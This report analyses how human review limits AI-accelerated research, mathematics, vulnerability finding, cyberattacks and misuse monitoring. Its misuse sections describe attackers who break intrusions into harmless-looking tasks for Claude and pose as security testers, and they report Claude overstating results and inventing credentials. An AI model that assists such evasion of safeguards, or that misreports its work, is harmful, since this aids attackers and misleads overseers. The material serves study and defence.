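In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published measures of how far agents had taken over their research. Anthropic's index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

Anthropic uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, and more than 90% of the work was at the level "AI collaborates" or higher. Bodkin and colleagues quote the scale's definition of "leads", in which the AI completes most of a task from a general request while the "human supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs." The 26% is therefore the share of work in which Claude does most of the task under a person's supervision. But as Bodkin and colleagues point out, the definition doesn't require the supervisor to understand what they approve. Anthropic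 also used its own models to assign the ratings.

Anthropic also reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one of its platforms. If one person could supervise five agents, as in the earlier fan-out example, they would need 6,000 supervisors. Either each person oversees far more than five agents or many agents run without close supervision, but the number of agents alone doesn't show which.

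OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that the company used its own metrics to judge success. According to Gear Live (2026), OpenAI's agents did about 3.1 workdays' worth of work for every eight hours a person put in, and a growing share of researchers ran four or more agents at once.

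They still needed help with longer tasks. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. This suggests that people's attention still limits how many such tasks OpenAI can run at once. Like the interruption rates in Claude Code, the figure is less useful as a measure of review because it doesn't show whether anyone checked the work when nobody intervened. It also covers only successful tasks, and the newsletter The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's success-rate charts leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

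Bodkin and colleagues quote a personal statement in which Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." If researchers intervene less often in the agents' work, it could mean that the agents are improving, that the researchers are paying less attention, or both.

Both companies chose what to measure and measured it themselves, and outsiders can't check the underlying records. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that evidence on automated AI research as a whole depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from AI companies.

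### Review, choice of problems or computing power

If review doesn't limit the pace of research at these companies, the most likely limits are choosing problems and computing power. Anthropic thinks people's main remaining advantage is research judgement. It tested part of this using 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Claude saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step, and another copy of Claude judged whether this was better than what the person had done. The best model's suggestion was judged better in 51% of comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

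In another Anthropic project, AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They tried to close the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed the experiments. Because the agents had a score to guide them, a person didn't need to read every attempt. Human judgement was still necessary afterwards, since the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

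Anthropic says its employees now have far more ideas, tools and projects than they can pursue. The reason may be a shortage of people to decide which ones are worth the effort, but it could also be too few reviewers or too little computing power to carry them all out.

The case for computing power is strongest where research means training models. OpenAI's experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but eWeek reports that the company's computing power had also grown substantially, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents. Kwa notes that computing power is tripling every year. By his formula, this alone would raise the pace of research about 1.6-fold a year.

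Computing power was a much smaller constraint at the company that doubled its pull requests. Its spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and it set no limit. Review was a more serious constraint there, but it can't explain everything. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. Older code may get stricter review, but it seems at least as likely that the tools, or the people using them, had more trouble with it.

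A similar gap appears further along, between writing software and releasing it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. Slow review could cause this gap by leaving finished code waiting, but so could extra code of little value or fixed release schedules. Adding reviewers would lead to more releases if slow review were the cause, but would make little difference in the other two cases.

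## Checking AI-produced science, proofs and security findings

A company whose reviewers fall behind can stop requiring a person to read some changes, but it can't make that decision for people outside the company. Mathematicians decide for themselves whether to accept a proof, referees whether to accept a paper, and open-source maintainers whether a reported security flaw is real. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's mathematical results and Anthropic's security reports gave these outsiders more than they could check in months.

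### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. It sorted the manuscripts into 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

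Some of the proofs also came in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported at the end of November that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. If each family has one main result, that is about 156 of the 372, and no computer has checked the other 216 or so. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version might contain errors, and it described the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers. It had been stricter in August, when it released ten results, all with Lean proofs, and took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

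The first errors were found within a day of the manuscripts' release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought the company should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

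Confirming a result takes much longer than finding an error in one. OpenAI's release of AI-written math papers included a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open problem in theoretical computer science. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported in October that mathematicians had not confirmed this or the other major claims, and that experts usually need months or years to check results of this size. An independent advisory group of mathematicians helped OpenAI plan the release but said its participation did not validate the results.

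Since then, outside mathematicians have mostly reported errors and first impressions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who has not had time to check most of the papers, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof.

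### What a proof checker leaves to people

To check a proof in Lean, someone first writes the theorem and its proof as code. Lean then tests whether each step follows from the definitions and results already accepted. A referee doesn't have to look for sign errors or missing cases in the proof, and checking for these is often the slowest part of refereeing.

Lean checks a proof of the statement in the code, but a person still has to check that this is the statement the mathematician meant, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out. Suppose someone wants to prove that every number of a certain kind has some property, but mistakenly defines the kind so that no number belongs to it. The theorem is then true because no number can be a counterexample, and Lean would accept the proof even though it proves nothing about the numbers the mathematician cared about.

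In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for moving fluids that carries a million-dollar prize. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the company's agents took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to write and check it in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the one in the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Even so, Lean has not checked the argument in the paper, which is what a mathematician would study to understand the solution.

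Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the result is new or interesting, or help anyone understand it. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions in the release, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't follow the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. If specialists can't follow a correct proof, it may not help them solve further problems.

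As a rough estimate, suppose a referee needs 40 hours for each main result, 30 to check the steps and ten to interpret the result and judge whether it matters. Refereeing all 372 would take 14,880 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. If Lean removes the 30 hours of checking for the 156 results that have a formal proof, the total falls to 10,200 hours. Even if every result had a formal proof, refereeing would still take 3,720 hours, a quarter of the original total.

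Mathematics passes the add-reviewers test, since adding competent readers would settle more of these results. But such readers are scarce, because only a few people may know a narrow problem well enough to judge a new answer to it. Lean eases this shortage by letting people who don't know the field check the steps. The 17 hours for Navier–Stokes suggest that writing a formal proof can be quick. But more than half of the main results in the October release still had no formal proof seven weeks later, so some may be much harder to formalise.

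In late October, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics. It did not publish the 1,147-page proof, so the company decides how many people can review it. A committee of five physicists is first checking whether the proof is correct. This may spare other mathematicians months of work on a faulty proof, but it also prevents anyone else from helping to find errors.

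### Research papers and their referees

Few research claims outside mathematics have a formal proof to check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can produce publishable AI research. The team gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. The graders had spent months on the same questions, and the agents couldn't look up the answers.

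One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model for tabular data can detect that new data differ from the data it was given before. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of access to the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed a bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft, but did none of the research engineering.

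The authors rejected both papers, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. They found the experiments poorly motivated and the writing hard to follow. One agent had tested a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. The other had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

More reviewers would not have made these papers acceptable, because the work was limited by the agents' judgement about which experiments to run and when to start again. The agents had already sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and their self-review never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. The self-review raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of redesigning the research.

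The study covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Still, the scores were far below acceptance, and a run with a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one of the questions had similar faults. Newer models may do better, but finding out would take days of attention per paper from someone who knows the question well, which is why Kirgis and colleagues could study only two questions.

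Conference referees have less time, perhaps only a few hours per paper. NeurIPS, the leading AI conference to which the original authors had submitted their papers, asks referees to examine the main arguments without verifying every line. Kirgis and colleagues say submissions to AI conferences are growing exponentially. Organisers match papers to referees automatically, and many papers go to people who are inexperienced or work on other topics.

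In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS measured how much a paper's acceptance depends on who reviews it by sending some papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. These experiments took place before agents could write whole papers, so AI did not cause the inconsistency.

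However, people can exploit peer review by submitting many AI-written papers, which take little effort to produce. Suppose a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance. Someone who submits 20 such papers has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. With three referees per paper, these submissions would also take up 60 reviews that could have gone to other work. An announcement that a conference has accepted an AI-written paper therefore means little unless the developer also reports how many were rejected. Sakana AI did disclose this for a later version of its AI Scientist, reporting that one of three manuscripts scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop.

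Sutherland similarly thinks OpenAI should publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. The advisory group had already recommended that AI companies disclose the model, prompts and computing time behind a result. OpenAI published the number of problems attempted and an average computing cost, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that it left out the prompts and the time spent on each problem. This information would help referees decide which results to check first, though it wouldn't make any single proof quicker to read.

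A conference could examine more papers if it had more referees who knew the field. But in sciences that rely on physical experiments, laboratory work may cause more delay than refereeing. The cell cultures in the earlier example need three weeks to grow. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study avoided this delay because their experiments ran entirely on computers.

### From a reported flaw to an installed repair

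A report of a security flaw makes people safer only after several steps. Someone finds a possible flaw, and a reviewer confirms that it is real and serious. The finder then tells the software's maintainers privately, the maintainers write and test a repair, and users install it. AI has made finding possible flaws much faster than the other steps.

CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, a figure drawn from a survey of some of the partners. Anthropic's own search of open-source software is easier to follow because the company publishes a running count. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers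 with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical analysis by a security vendor.

| | Late August or early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by a model | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 4,576 | 6,009 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

The model found more than eight new possible flaws for every one that people reviewed in this period. Reviewers checked about 20 a day. At that rate, checking the 31,590 still waiting on 2 November would take more than four years, even if the model found nothing else.

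In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026), Anthropic says it is "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings. In the project's first weeks, it had named patching as the bottleneck. Both descriptions fit the table. Review limits the number of confirmed reports, so more reviewers at Anthropic would certainly produce more of them. But repair seems to limit how much safer the software becomes. In about two months, the number of confirmed flaws rose by more than 1,400 and the number marked as fixed by only 15, so most of the extra reports would probably join a list of unrepaired flaws.

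The counts are imprecise. Confirmed flaws rose by 1,433 while reviewed ones rose by only 1,368, so Anthropic must have revised some earlier verdicts or changed how it counts. The number of repairs is probably too low, because VulnCheck has traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic's work, more than twice the 217 marked as fixed. VulnCheck also suspects that an error on Anthropic's page inflates the number of flaws disclosed to maintainers. Without a reliable figure for disclosures, it is hard to tell how many of the unrepaired flaws have been reported to maintainers and how many Anthropic has yet to report.

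#### Moving the review to the maintainers

In October, Anthropic began to offer a free service called OSS Scanner, which sends the model's reports directly to projects that sign up, before anyone at Anthropic has checked them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that maintainers who asked for unverified findings have received nearly 5,000. Maintainers get these reports sooner but have to check them themselves.

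How much work this creates depends on how many of the reports are right, and the evidence on that conflicts. Anthropic had professional security testers assess 97 serious findings from an early version of the scanner. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), 85 met the company's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have confirmed a much smaller share, about one in four of the reports they have assessed. Of 34 published reports, they rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity, and have yet to assess nine.

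The two groups may have been judging different things. The testers reviewed only findings rated high or critical and used Anthropic's criteria, while curl's maintainers decided what counts as a vulnerability in their program. Anthropic acknowledges that its reports can overstate severity or misstate a project's security assumptions. Curl may also have few serious flaws left to find. Either way, the 94.2% of reviewed findings that Anthropic lists as valid is a poor predictor of how useful the scanner will be to a particular project.

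Good evidence can make a report much quicker to check. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on widely used encryption software, called the AI reports from about 18 months earlier "appalling" but found Anthropic's as good as those from people, and sometimes better. He said an engineer can verify a flaw right away when the report includes a working demonstration. A person still has to decide whether the demonstrated flaw matters in practice, much as with a result proved in Lean.

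VulnCheck argues that many of the flaws don't matter much, because it knows of only two of the 442 being used by attackers. However, the number would also be low if maintainers fixed dangerous flaws before anyone could exploit them.

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says that many projects already receive more reports than they can handle, and that the service is for those that can keep up. For the others, Anthropic still checks reports first and agrees on a manageable rate before it sends a large batch. A project with one overworked volunteer therefore gets fewer reports, but its unreported flaws remain in the software.

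#### Shorter deadlines and slow repairs

Under Anthropic's current policy, maintainers normally have 90 days before the company makes a reported flaw public. For reports sent from January 2027, they will have 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Anthropic says another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw, so keeping it secret protects users for less time than it used to. The new deadlines don't cover findings that no person has reviewed.

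A shorter disclosure deadline may persuade a large company to assign more engineers to repairs, but it doesn't give volunteer maintainers more time. Suppose a project can repair four serious flaws a month and receives ten reports at once. It could repair all ten within a 90-day deadline, but with a 30-day deadline six would become public before they were repaired. Some maintainers are already missing the 90-day deadline, and Anthropic is giving them another 30 days before it publishes.

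Anthropic tries to speed up repairs by including a proposed patch where possible. A maintainer who receives one has less code to write, but must check that it closes the flaw without breaking something else. Part of the repair work then becomes review, which a second competent reader would help with.

Having more people read the reports does less to shorten the remaining delays. For example, it doesn't help a power company install an update sooner if the company has to shut down equipment to do so. Anthropic expects some repairs to take more than 30 days, especially in critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, or where engineers first have to change an internet protocol's definition. It will agree on separate timetables for these. It will normally publish the full technical details 30 days after a patch is available, down from 45, which leaves users less time to install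 the patch first.

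## Human work and human checks in the misuse of AI

Attackers can exploit a security flaw until it is repaired. An attacker may use AI agents to do this, but still has to choose the victims and check what the agents report. The companies that provide the models employ people to find and stop customers who misuse them, but there are far too many conversations for those people to read them all.

### What an attacker still has to do

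An attacker who uses AI to steal company secrets has to choose the target, because only the attacker knows whose secrets they want. They also have good reason to approve the riskiest steps themselves, since a mistake can alert the victim and waste the earlier work. They need to check the results too, as people do in honest work.

Suppose an intrusion takes an agent 20 hours and needs two hours of the attacker's attention. In a 40-hour week, one attacker can run 20 intrusions. Faster agents wouldn't raise that number, but cutting the attention to one hour would double it.

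In the best-known real case, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025, a group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms a handful of successful intrusions and estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. The group's software divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to copies of Claude. At its busiest, the software sent several requests a second, too many for a person to approve one by one.

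People kept a few decisions for themselves. They chose the targets, approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, authorised using stolen passwords to go further into a network, and decided which data to take. In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the findings and approving what to take.

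At the midpoints of the first pair of ranges, Claude works for two and a half hours and a person for six minutes. One operator could then supervise 26 intrusions at once, according to the fan-out formula for robots. The real number was probably much lower, because Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic says the group had to check every claimed result carefully. If checking raised the human time to 25 minutes per intrusion, one operator could supervise only seven at once.

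Outsiders have had little chance to check this account. AI CERTs reports that some researchers urged caution because of the limited independent validation. Anthropic's report doesn't include technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other investigators could look for in their own records, though its later reports on other groups do. Anthropic inferred the 80–90% figure from the speed, number and pattern of requests, and it doesn't explain how it counted a unit of work. The request rate is good evidence that nobody approved each action, but much weaker evidence for a particular percentage. Anthropic could also see only what happened in Claude, so its estimate may leave out hours the operators spent planning or using other tools.

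### How attackers have used agents since

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that every type of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals, now works in a similar way. People still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Some operators didn't understand the systems they had broken into and left the details to the AI.

One Chinese-speaking group left agents running unattended to search for software flaws and gather information. The agents looked for targets around the world, but the group did its hands-on work only against victims in China. A shortage of human attention could explain this pattern, although the group may have had other reasons.

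Attackers can save attention by repeating a method that works. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, using similar techniques with slight changes for each. The criminal's software also retested the AI agents' findings before adding them to a report. This check is easy to automate because software can try a stolen password to see whether it works. It is harder to test whether a stolen document is valuable, which may be why people still made that decision themselves.

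Most of the attackers Anthropic has caught used AI for less than this. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The users of 69% of these accounts had asked Claude to help develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% had used it to move through a network after breaking in. The rest either did that part without Claude or never got that far.

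The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise. Anthropic chose these accounts because it had enough detail to classify them, so they may not be typical even of the accounts it banned.

Online fraud also still seems to need many workers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a network of ChatGPT accounts, very likely run from Cambodia. Some of the material suggested links to human trafficking and forced criminality, though OpenAI couldn't determine what had happened to the individual users. Gangs would have less reason to force people into this work if AI could do all of it.

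### A simulated attack without human decisions

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far a model can carry a cyberattack by itself. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps from first exploration to full takeover and would take a person an estimated 20 hours, according to AISI. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to finish the attack. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

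Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely, and chance could easily produce a difference of this size. But the newer version also completed a second simulated network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* also describes the later version as much stronger.

If an attacker had to spend two minutes approving each of the 32 steps, one attack would take about an hour of their attention. With a model that can finish alone, the attacker can skip those approvals. The model doesn't have to be reliable, as long as the attacker can run it again. Three independent attempts give a 66% chance of at least one success if each attempt has a 30% chance of succeeding, and 94% if each has a 60% chance.

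But a real company might not allow a second attempt, because its security team could respond to the first failure by closing the way in. The simulated network has no security staff, and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alert. The simulation also starts after the attacker has gained access to the network, and it supplies the goal. AISI says it can't tell from these results whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

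The consulting firm Booz Allen has since tested several models on a network with some defences. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, only Claude Mythos reached the end. The firm scored each model only on actions confirmed by the network's records, ignoring the model's own claims. An attacker would also have to check an agent's report of success before relying on it.

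### When the person can't judge the answer

Someone with little skill can often check software by running it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In a laboratory, a mistake may take days to appear, and a beginner may then not know which step caused it.

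Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with this kind of work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks that model the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use.

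Three of the tasks made up the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed it, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

The models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials. Participants who used them submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the other group but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know enough to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer or ask a useful follow-up question. An expert with the same model could discard the bad suggestions. This difference may help explain why models do well on biology tests written by experts but gave these beginners little help.

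The trial wasn't designed to isolate this cause. Participants may have failed because they lacked manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show manual technique. Participants with model access may also have used the models badly, since 40% of them never uploaded an image for analysis. A direct test would be to plant known errors in a model's answers and count how many beginners and experts notice them, as the coding experiment with hidden defects did with programmers.

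The result also doesn't rule out a useful amount of help. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

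These were mid-2025 models, and later ones may make fewer mistakes. That would help beginners even if they got no better at judging the answers, because there would be fewer bad answers to catch.

### From a flagged conversation to a banned account

If someone asks a commercial chatbot for help with a crime, a reviewer at the company may read the conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this process for ChatGPT conversations that suggest violence or other harm. Classifiers and other automated systems flag the conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context and looks at the account's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, send it for more detailed review, or decide that the user has broken the rules. In serious cases OpenAI bans the user, looks for their other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal,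 which requires more review.

A few cases that suggest serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

OpenAI's description doesn't include how many reviewers it has, how many flags they receive or how long each one takes. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes the company as saying that conversations about harming others go to "a small team" that can ban accounts. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* gives a hint of the volume. It relays a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of users had asked about poisons and bioweapons since the previous summer, and that OpenAI suspended the accounts.

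Anthropic publishes more about its cases, but not about its staff. During its ten-day investigation of GTG-1002, it banned accounts as it found them and used Claude extensively to analyse the data. Anthropic doesn't say how many investigators took part. The 832 accounts in the later study are only some of those it banned that year, and Guru and colleagues don't give the total.

The GTG-1002 case also shows why a reviewer may need to read more than one message. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Each small task looked harmless by itself, but the sustained activity eventually led to detection. An attacker who uses agents to save labour may therefore be easier to notice, but investigators then have thousands of requests to examine.

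Adding reviewers doesn't help if the problem is what the company does after a review. OraCore's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test*, citing CBS News, says that in 2025 OpenAI flagged and banned the account of the person who later carried out the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Reviewers had found the account, but the company didn't tell the police because it judged that the case fell short of its standard for a referral.

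### Why most flags are false

Suppose a company handles a million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier detects 99% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it flags 99 harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about nine in ten of the roughly 1,100 flags are false even though the classifier is accurate. Reviewing all the flags at ten minutes each would take about 183 hours a day, or 23 people working eight hours each.

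If the company grew to ten million conversations a day but the number of harmful ones stayed at 100, there would be about 10,000 false alarms, and review would take nearly 1,700 hours a day.

A company with too few reviewers might catch more misuse with a less sensitive classifier. Suppose the original company has 40 hours of reviewer time a day, enough for 240 flags. If reviewers pick flags at random from the 1,100, they will read about 22 of the harmful conversations. With a stricter threshold, the classifier might detect 90% of harmful conversations but raise false alarms on only 0.01% of harmless ones. This would produce about 190 flags, and the reviewers could read them all, including 90 harmful conversations.

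Reviewing the most suspicious flags first would narrow this gap, if the classifier's scores are good enough to rank them. The example also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful conversation they read, but they will probably miss some because most of what they see is harmless. The same condition wore down attention in the approval experiments.

### Vetting the customer

A company can also block dangerous requests automatically. But security testers often make the same requests as attackers, so a strict block also stops legitimate work. Guru and colleagues describe Anthropic's answer, the Cyber Verification Program, which lets people who do defensive security work keep using the models for some of these riskier tasks. Project Glasswing similarly gave selected partners access to a model that Anthropic had not released to the public.

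Vetting a customer once can save reviewers a lot of time. Suppose a security firm triggers 20 flags a day, and each takes ten minutes to review. If a thorough check of the firm takes six hours, reviewers recover that time within two days. Guru and colleagues don't report how long Anthropic's checks take or how many people apply.

Vetting can fail if someone else uses a vetted customer's account. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker who worked for a month entirely with stolen API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to a model. The activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. Another attacker tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

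Only one of the misuse cases in that report involved Anthropic's Mythos-class models, and it was an attempt at distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Effective restrictions would produce this result, but Anthropic can only report the misuse it detects.

### Following up DNA orders

Some human checks apply whether or not the misuser had help from AI. Laboratories order synthetic DNA mostly for purposes such as developing vaccines and diagnostic tests, but a malicious buyer could use it to create a dangerous pathogen. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* describes how the companies that make the DNA should screen orders. Software compares the ordered sequence with known sequences of concern, and the company checks the customer's identity. If the software flags the order, the company must also verify that the customer is a legitimate user with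 a legitimate purpose.

*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) finds that official guidance now largely agrees on these practices. It is less clear how much checking is enough and how a company should decide in doubtful cases.

Most of the expense of gene synthesis screening comes from the people who follow up on flagged sequences. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) says that screening software is generally cheap, but reviewing flagged sequences usually requires highly skilled staff. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* reports that many public commenters on a US government screening framework named the manual review of false alarms as the greatest cost.

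*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites an estimate of £0.95 per order for checking the legitimacy of customers who buy gene-length DNA. In the study itself, manually screening a customer who had ordered a sequence of concern cost $14.04, and AI assistance reduced this to $1.18. The manual screeners passed about 80% of the checks on their work. The test used only 41 customer profiles. DNA companies don't seem to publish how many orders they flag or how many staff follow them up.

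A company can avoid these costs by screening less. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* reports that practice is uneven under the UK's voluntary guidance and that the US system relies on companies' own statements. A stricter stage of the US framework, planned for October 2026, would have required companies to screen stretches of 50 nucleotides, the units of a DNA sequence, instead of 200. Shorter stretches are more likely to match something harmless, so this would probably have created more work for reviewers. But a presidential order in May 2025 called for revising or replacing the framework, and *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* described the rules as still in flux in July 2026.

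The updated framework discussed in *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* asks customers to declare sequences of concern and prove their legitimacy when they order, so the reviewer has less to find out. This requirement doesn't help with benchtop machines, which make DNA in the buyer's laboratory and leave no DNA order for a company to review.

### Models on a user's own machine

Something similar happens when people run a language model on their own computers. Developers of open-weight models publish the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download. The developer then can't see the user's conversations, so there is nothing for a classifier to flag or an investigator to read. It can't ban the user or withdraw the copies either. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, users can often also undo the training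 that makes a model refuse harmful requests. (A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can still monitor its customers.)

AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. An attacker who chose GLM-5.2 to avoid a company's reviewers would therefore have to do more of the work, or supervise the model more closely, than one who used the best closed model.

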